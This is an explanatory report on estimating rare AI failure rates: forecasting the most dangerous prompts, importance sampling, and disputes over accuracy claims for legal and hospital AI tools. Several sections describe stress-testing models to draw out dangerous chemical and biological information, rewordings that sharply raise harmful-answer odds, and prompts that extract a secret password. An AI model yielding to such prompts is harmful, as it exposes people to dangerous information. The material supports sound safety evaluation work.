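Suppose an AI system fails in 1 of every 10 million conversations, and an evaluator tests it on a million. The evaluator will probably see no failures, and the rule of three then gives a 95% confidence upper bound of 3 in a million, which is 30 times the true rate. If the service handles a billion conversations, the failure will occur about 100 times.

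*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) warns that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once a model is widely used. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks on which models score almost perfectly don't distinguish 99.9% reliability from 99.999%, a difference between 1,000 failures and 10 in a million answers.

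A failure can be rare because few prompts cause it, or because the prompts that can cause it rarely do so. Researchers have developed methods for both cases.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each prompt in a test will produce a harmful answer. This "elicitation probability" is the same as e(x), with a harmful behaviour in place of a falsehood. A prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 runs is more dangerous than one that does so once in a billion, but both will almost always look safe if a tester tries them only once. The paper then studies how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of prompts increases.

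For this they use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They convert each elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, they assume that for the highest scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The method fits this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast how dangerous the worst of n prompts will be, it sets S to 1/n, solves for ψ, and converts the result back to a probability.

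This means −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The invented example below starts from a test of 1,000 prompts. One prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous prompt reaches 10⁻⁴. Since −log p has shrunk from 6 to 4, the forecast multiplies it by two thirds for each further tenfold increase in prompts.

| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
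|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶, or 1 in a million | Test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 10^−2.67, or 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.78, or 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−1.19, or 6.5% | Forecast |

The line gives three forecasts. The first is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts, as in the table. The second is the share of prompts whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. The third is the chance of at least one failure if each of the n prompts receives one answer. That chance can be high even when no single prompt is likely to produce a failure. For example, it is 63% for 100,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure.

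Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They had an AI model write 100,000 prompts for each substance, and made forecasts from a few hundred or a thousand of them. The models they tested were two versions of Anthropic's Claude and the base models from which Anthropic had trained them. To save computing time, they usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which software can calculate without generating any answers. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They measured average errors on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts these into factors.

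| Forecast | Extreme value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 | 250 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 20 | 300 |

An average error of a factor of 50 is large, although 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even these errors were less than two percentage points. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts were better when they were made using 900 prompts, with 86% within a factor of ten.

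A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The extreme value method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues generated full answers and checked them for useful instructions. The forecasts there were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time.

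### When the tail changes shape

These tests covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, so a forecast from a thousand prompts to a billion extends the line a thousand times further than anyone has checked. Jones and colleagues also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, but in real use, attackers may adapt to the model and ordinary users may find new uses for it. Replaying recent conversations, as OpenAI does, only partly solves this problem.

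Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, say a forecast is accurate only if the highest scores continue along the same straight line and the test includes the kinds of prompt that will cause the worst failures. They checked the forecasts on real user prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of conversations, measuring the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast made from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

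This result is consistent with the earlier finding that most forecasts were too high. Schwarzer and Niekum show that when the tail is straight, random variation in the ten highest scores tends to make the forecast too high. Upward curvature or a missing kind of prompt makes it too low, so an evaluator can't treat the usual overestimate as a safety margin.

They also built a test that was missing one kind of prompt. A model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were much more effective than the rest at extracting it. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. Fitting a line to the scores of the ordinary prompts could not predict how effective the others were.

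Their remedy is to change the model instead of the forecast. They trained it so that its highest scores in a large set of prompts would follow the line fitted to a small sample. On passwords it had not seen in training, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But the training needs examples of the rare prompts, so it does not protect against kinds the developer has not thought of.

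### Measuring small probabilities with fewer answers

Forecasts of this kind need an elicitation probability for each prompt, and measuring a small one directly takes many answers. If a prompt fails once in 10,000 runs, 500 answers have a 95% chance of containing no failure. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of answers needed by importance sampling, in which the evaluator samples from a source where failures are common and then corrects the estimate for the difference.

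They first make altered versions of the model that are more willing to give harmful answers. Using a tenth of the prompts, they choose the version that should give the most stable estimates. They then draw k answers from that version and calculate

(1/k) Σ h(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

Here h is 1 if answer yᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise, p is the probability that the original model would give that answer, and q is the probability that the altered model would. Suppose the altered model gives 50 harmful answers out of 500. Assume for simplicity that the original model is 1,000 times less likely to give each of them, though in practice the ratio varies between answers. The estimate is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

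On the 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 answers per request generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct counting, and only 500 answers for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The evidence is weaker for the smallest probabilities. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, 10,000 answers contain only one failure on average, so the direct count is unreliable. The comparison also excluded prompts for which that count was zero. One estimate was 5 in a trillion, which is too small to check by direct counting.

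Measuring each prompt with less compute let Angell and colleagues study the effect of wording. They had a language model rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each, which gave 7,725 prompts. The rewrites were not designed to defeat safeguards, but they often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the probability rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the most dangerous rewording. A low failure probability for one wording is therefore poor evidence about other wordings in the same set of allowed prompts.

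They then randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 prompts to an evaluation set and 70% to a deployment set. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation prompts whose harm probability is no higher than τ, the predicted chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 1% of evaluation prompts have a harm probability above 10%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new prompts will too. The predictions closely matched the results in the deployment set.

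This test was easier than the one Jones and colleagues set themselves, because the deployment set was only about 2.3 times the size of the evaluation set and a random split puts rewordings of almost every request in both. The formula also cannot predict anything worse than the evaluator has already seen. If no evaluation prompt exceeds τ, then F(τ) is 1 and the predicted risk is zero for any number of new prompts. To predict worse failures, the evaluator has to fit the tail of the distribution. The two methods could be combined by using importance sampling to estimate the elicitation probabilities and extreme value theory to extrapolate from them.

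Later work has estimated lower failure rates. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compare a model before and after safety training. They push the model in the opposite direction from that training until failures become common, measure the failure rate and how steeply it is changing at that point, and extrapolate back to the trained model. They also reweight the same answers by importance sampling. With about 1,000 graded answers, they estimated failure rates as low as 1 in 100,000, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

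All such methods can miss a failure that the altered model does not produce. A comment on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, which describes a related method, gives the example of a model that sometimes insults users. If the altered version says "numbskull" more often but not "buffoon", the estimate will leave out most of the insults that use "buffoon". Reichherzer and colleagues found that reweighting worked best on short pieces of code that could fail in only one way, and was sometimes badly wrong on longer ones that could fail in several. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards unfinished answers that seem to be heading for a failure.

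Access is another obstacle. Angell and colleagues' method requires the model's weights, and Reichherzer and colleagues' method requires its full word probabilities both before and after training. Developers have these for their own products, and anyone can get them for some openly released models, but an outsider testing a commercial chatbot usually cannot get them.

### Oversampling risky prompts

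Evaluators can apply the same correction to prompts, and for that they need no access to the model's internals. They test risky prompts more often than users send them, then give each result less weight. If P(x) is the share of users' prompts that are x, and Q(x) is the share in the test, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) Σ z(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

where z is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a chatbot invents a drug dose in 1% of its answers to a risky kind of prompt that makes up 0.1% of traffic, and never does so elsewhere. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000, so a random sample of 10,000 prompts has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure. An evaluator who instead tests 5,000 risky prompts will find about 50 failures. Multiplying the measured 1% by the 0.1% share of traffic then gives the overall rate, with a relative margin of error of about 30%.

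The evaluator uses the other 5,000 tests on ordinary prompts and finds no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate on those prompts could still be as high as 60 in 100,000, far above the estimate of 1 in 100,000 for the whole service. A single failure in those tests would have raised that estimate to about 21 in 100,000. The low estimate is therefore trustworthy only if the evaluator has good reason to think that nearly all failures come from the risky prompts.

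Choosing carefully which answers to check reduces the number that people have to grade. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) studied programs that sort items into categories. They divided the items into groups, sampled each group in proportion to its size, and within each group oversampled the items that the program seemed most likely to get wrong. For a program that misread about 1% of handwritten digits, checking 100 items this way gave an estimate with about one ninth the squared error of random sampling. Oversampling without the groups was no better than random sampling on a small breast cancer dataset, where the program's apparent uncertainty poorly predicted its mistakes. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies related methods to language models for code.

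### Using these methods for falsehoods

Jones et al. and Angell et al. mainly studied harmful outputs, so applying their methods to falsehoods is an extension. In the closest test so far, Angell et al. used just 20 leading questions to measure how often two models made things up. One question asked about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct counting for any given number of answers, but the models hallucinated often enough that its advantage was smaller than for rarer behaviour.

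Forecasting the highest e(x) is often pointless for falsehoods, because a small test may already contain a question that the system nearly always gets wrong, like the letter-counting question that DeepSeek-V3 failed ten times out of ten. The maximum is then close to 1 and can barely increase. Forecasting how many prompts have an e(x) above some threshold, or the highest probability of one specified falsehood, would be more useful. For example, an election office could choose a wrong polling date and forecast the highest probability that any of a million voters' questions would produce it. That forecast wouldn't count other wrong dates, just as Jones and colleagues' measurements of one harmful sentence didn't count the same instructions in different words.

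Checking answers for falsehoods is also harder than checking them for harm, because a grader can often recognise a harmful answer from the text alone but has to look up the facts to recognise a false one. If one answer in 100,000 contains a certain kind of falsehood, and the grader wrongly flags one true answer in 1,000, there will be about 100 false alarms for every real error. A person would have to check every flagged answer before the evaluator could report a rate.

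## Accuracy claims made by sellers of legal and hospital software

Sellers of professional software have advertised very low error rates, which are hard to verify, and some have claimed to avoid hallucinations altogether. Researchers from Stanford and Yale tested legal research tools whose makers said they had solved the problem of hallucinations, and the Texas attorney general investigated a company that advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000 for its hospital software.

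### Testing "hallucination-free" legal research

Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis dominate legal research in the United States, and both began adding AI assistants to their databases in late 2023. Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on content from Westlaw, its research service. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Like the legal systems that Das and colleagues tested, these products retrieve documents for a language model to work from, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

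With RAG, the search may still return a case that a later court has overruled, or the model may misread the right case. When somebody asked LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it cited a real case.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these products on 202 questions. They took 40 questions from existing collections, half of them from bar exam practice material, and wrote or adapted the rest. They registered the list in March 2024, before testing, so they could not later pick the questions the products got wrong.

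| Kind of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Bar exam questions and questions about legal doctrine |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Whether employers in one group of states must help disabled staff who have trouble commuting |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case showing that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case |

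Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the point. They marked refusals and uncited correct answers as incomplete. An accurate answer had to be correct and properly sourced, but it did not have to cover everything the user asked. The last column of the table below, calculated from their results, excludes incomplete answers.

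| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on the same share of questions, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers, and nearly half of those contained hallucinations. All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which answered without a database.

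With 202 questions, the margin of error on the hallucination rates is five to seven percentage points. Grading legal answers also takes judgement. When a fourth person independently graded 48 of the answers, the new grade matched the original on 41 (85%).

Westlaw's tool hallucinated in 44% of its complete answers, compared with 21% for Lexis+ AI. Length explains part of the difference, because Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If Lexis+ AI had written 350 words with the same error rate per word, and the errors were independent, about 31% of its complete answers would have contained a hallucination. Length therefore probably accounts for less than half of the difference.

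The errors were often subtle. Westlaw's tool generated the false statement that Nebraska's highest court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court on federal law, which no state court can do. It also described several rulings as the opposite of what the courts had decided. The citations for these errors usually led to real documents, so a lawyer would have had to read them to find the mistakes.

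LexisNexis could argue that such errors did not break its promise, which covered only "linked" citations. Legal Dive quotes its chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, as saying that "linked" means the user can open the reference through a hyperlink. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool could keep this promise by citing the same famous case for every question. The promise covers whether the cited document exists, but a lawyer also needs to know whether it supports the answer.

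Pfeifer also said that LexisNexis's own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate. But a LexisNexis announcement still highlighted the study's finding that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI. Its later advertising was more modest. The title of *No Surprises* (Wellen, 2025), a post on the company's website, claims only that the product "reduces" hallucinations.

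### The dispute over products and questions

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, did not cover Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access three times. The researchers tested Ask Practical Law AI instead. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters objected that this product was not meant for researching cases and statutes. LawNext (2024) added that the study twice quoted a Thomson Reuters executive's claim that RAG cut hallucinations "to nearly zero", although he was talking about the Westlaw tool.

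Both objections were fair. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles written by the company's own lawyers, which helps explain why it left so many questions unanswered. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, and they asked it the same questions in late May. It answered accurately about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated about twice as often, 33% of the time. The product the executive had described therefore hallucinated most often of the three, at a rate far from "nearly zero".

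Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters, then replied on the company's blog that the study included types of question that customers rarely or never asked. Thomson Reuters reported about 90% accuracy in internal tests, "based on how our customers use it". The tests used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled any disagreement.

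The 90% claim is about a rate across the questions users actually ask, so a test on deliberately hard questions cannot refute it. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge in their preprint that they did not try to estimate how often the tools hallucinate across all lawyers' questions. They point out that only the sellers know what lawyers ask, and that the mix of questions may depend on what the sellers say about reliability. A lawyer who believes that a tool never hallucinates may trust it with harder questions.

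A promise to avoid hallucinations is easier to refute than a claimed accuracy rate because it applies to every question a lawyer might reasonably ask. A few dozen hallucinations on such questions disprove it, even if the questions are not typical. The study was therefore well suited to testing the original advertising, but not the 90% accuracy rate that Thomson Reuters claimed afterwards.

A different mix of the same four kinds of question is unlikely to explain the gap between 42% and 90%. Magesh and colleagues consider general research the main use of these products. If Westlaw's tool had been 90% accurate on the 80 general research questions, it would have had to answer only about 13 of the other 122 accurately to average 42% over the whole test. That is implausible because the tool often corrected the false premise in the 22 questions that contained one.

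More lenient grading could explain part of the gap. If Thomson Reuters had counted every incomplete answer as accurate, the tool would have scored 67% on the Stanford questions. To reach 90%, the company's graders would also have had to accept about 70% of the answers that Magesh and colleagues marked as hallucinated. The company's test questions were therefore probably easier, even within each category. Outsiders could check this if Thomson Reuters released a sample of its questions and its grading rules.

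In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) later argued that a single percentage counts every error equally, however harmful it is. He separates wrong references in a correct answer, wrong statements in a mostly correct answer, and answers that are entirely wrong. The company's tests had found few entirely wrong answers, and he considers the other errors low-risk because lawyers should notice them when they read the cited cases. Magesh and colleagues think a real case cited for the wrong point can be more dangerous than an invented one because it is harder to spot.

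Which side is right depends on how carefully lawyers check the answers, and neither side measured that. Dahn writes that lawyers would have to check every answer even if the error rate fell to 1%. When Dahn wrote this, customers had already sent the tool more than 1.5 million questions. If 10% of the answers were inaccurate, as the company's figure implies, about 150,000 contained errors for lawyers to catch. Magesh and colleagues point out that checking every statement and citation also uses up some of the time the tool saves.

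### Newer tests of legal research tools

The Stanford results describe products from early 2024, and both companies have changed their tools since then. In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published a newer test of legal research. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared ChatGPT and three specialised products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with a group of human lawyers on 200 questions of kinds common in private practice. An answer counted as accurate only if it was correct in substance and contained nothing incorrect, and accuracy made up half of the overall score.

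LawNext (2025) reports that all four AI products scored within four points of one another. On 200 questions, the difference between two products that are each about 80% accurate has a margin of error of about eight points, so the test is too small to rank products this close together. ChatGPT, which anyone can use, did about as well as the products built for lawyers.

Alexi advertised that it had scored 80% on accuracy, compared with 71% for the lawyers. The nine-point lead is only slightly larger than its margin of error. But law firms can learn something from the comparison that they could not learn from the Stanford study, because their alternative is a human researcher who also makes mistakes. A fifth of Alexi's answers still failed the accuracy standard, so a firm that read only "more accurate than lawyers" might not realise how much checking remained.

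Westlaw and Lexis+ AI do not appear in the results of the Vals legal research evaluation. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major seller took part but then did not want its results made public. If sellers can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published scores will tend to be higher than those of the market as a whole. Suppose six products score 85%, 80%, 78%, 74%, 65% and 60%. If the sellers of the two weakest withdraw, the published average rises from 74% to 79%.

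The 2024 and 2025 figures do not show how much legal tools have improved, because the products, questions and grading rules all differed. In the 2026 test by Das and colleagues, even a system using GPT-5 made unsupported claims in a fifth of its answers, which suggests that better models have not solved the problem.

### Pieces Technologies and severe hallucinations

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' records and drafts clinical notes. According to the law firm Goodwin (2024), the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" and a "severe hallucination rate", both below 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. At least four major Texas hospitals used the software. The company announced that the software had written more than 5.4 million summaries for hospital inpatients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle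 allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

On 18 September 2024, Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, announced a settlement with Pieces over allegations that it had made false and misleading statements about its software's accuracy and safety. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* quotes the state's conclusion that the advertised rate was "likely inaccurate" and its allegation that the claims "may have violated" the Texas law against deceptive trade practices. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the rate was accurate.

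Pieces paid no money in the settlement, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. When it advertises a measure of its software's accuracy, it must either state clearly what the measure means and how it calculated the result, or have an independent auditor substantiate the claim. Legal Newsline reports that Pieces also agreed to make sure hospital staff understand how far they should rely on the software.

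Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately. It noted that the agreement lasts five years and that the attorney general can end it after one. It also said the industry had no standard for classifying the severity of hallucinations. If that is true, buyers depend even more on the seller's own definition.

A "severe hallucination rate" could be very low even if errors were common. If 2% of summaries contained an error, and Pieces classed one in 2,000 of those errors as severe, the advertised rate would be 1 in 100,000. A stricter definition of "severe" would lower the rate without changing the summaries. A doctor would therefore need to know which errors, such as a wrong date or a missing allergy, Pieces did not count as severe.

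The figure "<1 per 100,000" also lacks a stated denominator, which could be summaries or individual statements. At a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000, 5.4 million summaries would contain 54 severe hallucinations if the rate is per summary, or about 1,080 if it is per statement and each summary contains 20 statements.

### How much evidence the hospital claim would need

Public accounts of the case contain little information about how Pieces arrived at its figures. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors before the company could be 95% confident that the severe error rate was below 1 in 100,000. Each severe error they found would increase the number of summaries required, as the table shows.

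| Severe errors found | Summaries needed to support a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |
| 5 | 1,050,000 |

Pieces had written 5.4 million summaries, more than enough for a test of 300,000. But if a clinician needed five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, the test would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years for one person working full time. Reviewing 1,000 summaries would be much more practical, but finding no severe errors in them would only show that the rate was probably below 0.3%, which is 300 times the advertised limit.

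An automatic checker could reduce the work by picking out suspicious summaries for clinicians to read. If it catches 80% of severe errors, the required number of summaries rises from 300,000 to 375,000 to allow for those it misses. To measure how many it misses, the company could insert known errors into a few hundred summaries and count how many the checker finds. The inserted errors would have to resemble the software's real ones, or the test might overstate how many the checker catches in use.

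Complaints from hospitals are a poor substitute for a review because staff may miss errors or not report them. Suppose staff reported 40 severe errors in 5.4 million summaries, which is below the claimed rate of 1 in 100,000. If they noticed and reported only one severe error in 20, the true number would be 800, or about 15 in 100,000.

The summaries also have to come from real use. A sample from one hospital, or from patients with short and simple records, provides little evidence about the error rate in an intensive care unit elsewhere. Software that writes a new summary for the same patient every day may repeat a mistake, so 300,000 summaries of 60,000 patients are weaker evidence than summaries of 300,000 different patients.

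None of this shows that the advertised rate was false, and the actual rate could have been even lower. But only a very large review, or a forecasting method that the company had validated on this kind of error, could have given hospitals good reason to believe the advertised rate.

### US rules on unsupported claims

Texas used an ordinary consumer protection law against Pieces, and US federal regulators have taken the same approach. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal law against deceptive advertising, announced a case against Workado. The company had advertised its program for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. In independent testing on general-purpose content, the program was right only 53% of the time, compared with 50% on average for a coin toss.

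According to the FTC, Workado claimed to have developed the program with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the agency alleged that the company had trained the underlying model to classify only academic writing effectively. The advertised figure could therefore have been roughly right for academic writing and badly wrong for most customers. Suppose the program was 98% accurate on academic writing and 53% accurate on everything else. If a tenth of customers' texts were academic, its accuracy across all their texts would be 57.5%.

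The FTC's final order of August 2025 prohibits Workado from advertising the effectiveness of such a program unless the claim is not misleading and the company has "competent and reliable evidence" at the time. Workado must also keep the evidence and notify eligible customers about the settlement. A claim made without evidence would violate the order even if it later turned out to be true. In the hospital case, this standard would require a company to do the review before advertising the rate.

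Under the Texas agreement, Pieces could disclose that it had checked 1,000 summaries and leave hospitals to decide whether that was enough. The FTC order instead requires evidence good enough to support a claim, but does not specify a sample size or a mix of texts. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (May 2025) that standards of evidence for claims about AI performance were still developing. The order and the agreement each bind only the company that agreed to it, although other sellers can treat them as a warning.

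### The EU's duty to declare accuracy

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be appropriately accurate for their purpose, and their providers to declare the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also state the accuracy for which the provider tested the system and which users can expect, any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people.

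These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring or credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Most systems on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

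The duties would cover only some products like the ones in these disputes. The Act's list includes AI that helps judges research and interpret the law, but not a research tool sold only to law firms. Hospital summary software would count as high-risk if it were a medical device that needed an outside safety assessment, which depends on what its maker intends it to do. The rules would usually not cover an ordinary chatbot. The Act applies to any provider that sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, 2026).

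Articles 13 and 15 do not specify how a provider must choose its test questions. The maker of a research tool for judges could test it on bar exam questions or on a random sample of judges' queries and get very different results. Providers must state the accuracy that users "can expect", which favours the random sample, but technical standards may have to settle the details. European standards bodies had not published theirs as of July 2026, according to Data Protection Report (2026). Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it complies with the Act.

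## The three designs compared, and the claims each supports

A provider who must declare an accuracy figure under EU rules, or a seller who wants to advertise one, can measure a test-set, user-weighted or worst-case error rate. Each needs different data and supports a different claim.

| | Test-set rate | User-weighted rate | Worst-case rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it estimates | Average error on questions the evaluator chose | Average error on the prompts users send | Highest error probability among the allowed prompts |
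| Data needed | Questions with reliable reference answers | A random sample of real prompts and answers | A definition of the allowed prompts, a search method and a limit on attempts |
| Who can run it | Anyone who can use the product | The company that holds the records, or an auditor it admits | Anyone can search for failures, but some estimates of rare ones need the model's weights |
| How it goes wrong | The questions differ from real use, have wrong reference answers or were in the training data | Use changes, some users are missing, or failures are too rare to appear | The search misses the worst prompts, or the limits are too loose to mean anything |
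| Strongest claim | "Wrong on 9% of these questions, and probably on a similar share of questions like them" | "Wrong in 1.8% of answers to these users in this period" | "At least one allowed prompt fails this often, and testers with this budget found none worse" |
| Cases | Oumi's test of AI Overviews, the study of legal research tools, NewsGuard's monitor | OpenAI's tests on ChatGPT conversations, the study of damaged Wikipedia pages | Automated searches for rewordings, forecasts of the most dangerous prompt |

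Many of the disputes over these cases began when somebody used a result from one column to support or attack a claim from another. Multiplying Oumi's error rate by Google's traffic treats a test-set rate as a user-weighted one. Comparing the legal study's results with Thomson Reuters's claim of 90% accuracy on customers' questions would do the same. A low average error rate across users also doesn't show that a product will withstand someone who keeps trying to break it.

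The test-set design makes products easiest to compare because an evaluator can ask every product the same questions, and a second evaluator can repeat the test. Two companies' user-weighted rates are harder to compare because their users ask different questions.

### Theorems about unavoidable errors

Researchers have also tried to prove that language models must make errors, or that they need not. Their results concern different rates and rest on different assumptions, which is why they seem to contradict one another.

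Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proved a worst-case result. They treat a language model as any program that returns an output for every prompt, and the truth as a function that assigns one correct answer to each prompt. Their proof uses diagonalisation, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. It lists all the models in some class, lists all the prompts, and chooses the truth so that model 1 is wrong on prompt 1, model 2 on prompt 2, and so on. Here is a small invented version with yes-or-no questions:

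| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model 3 | No | No | No |
| Truth | No | No | Yes |

Every model is wrong at least once. If answers can be any text, the correct answer to prompt n can differ from the answers of all the first n models, for every n. Each model is then wrong on infinitely many prompts.

The proof assumes that there are infinitely many possible prompts, that the model learns only from examples of prompts with correct answers, and that the correct answers can be whatever would make the model wrong. It doesn't show that the facts people ask about are arranged this way. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli identify some real tasks that current models must eventually fail, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, of which there are about a trillion at n = 40. The theorem does not cover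 systems that consult outside information, such as a database, or models that never answer. It also gives no probabilities, which Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli acknowledge as a limitation.

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) replied with a result about the user-weighted rate. They define the hallucination probability as the chance that a prompt drawn from a given distribution receives an unacceptable answer. They prove that, for any distribution and any truth that allows at least one acceptable answer to each prompt, some training method can bring this probability arbitrarily close to zero.

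The proof by Suzuki and colleagues requires training data that is correct and comes from the same distribution as the users' prompts. Their method memorises answers to short prompts. With enough data, it will have seen nearly all the short prompts that people send, and very long prompts are rare. The amount of data needed may be enormous, because there are more than 10²⁸ possible prompts of just 20 letters and spaces. They don't propose building such a system, and they note that realistic assumptions about language would reduce the amount of data needed.

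Both theorems can hold for the same model because infinitely many prompts can make up a tiny share of traffic. Suppose prompt 1 accounts for half of all traffic, prompt 2 for a quarter, prompt 3 for an eighth, and so on. A model that is right on only the first 20 prompts makes infinitely many errors. Its worst-case error rate is 100%, but its user-weighted error rate is (1/2)²⁰, or about 1 in a million.

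Suzuki and colleagues conclude that hallucinations that cause practical trouble come from the data or the algorithm, not from a limit proved by diagonalisation. They note that information theory routinely treats errors of arbitrarily small probability as negligible, though they accept that this depends on the application. An error rate of 1 in a million still means about 1,000 wrong answers over a billion prompts. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) still uses the diagonal proof that hallucination is inevitable, and concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". The proof does not support that conclusion, because it does not establish how often people send the prompts that fail.

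Kalai and colleagues also work with a distribution of prompts, but they prove a lower limit on the error rate. It applies to base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. Their clearest case is arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where knowing one person's date doesn't help with another's. If s is the share of N training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, then with at least 99% probability

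error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The 364 is the number of wrong dates for each birthday. δ measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training data. If s is 20%, N is a billion examples and δ is zero, the model must be wrong at least 18.9% of the time. With only a million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls to 7.7%, because the formula subtracts more for chance.

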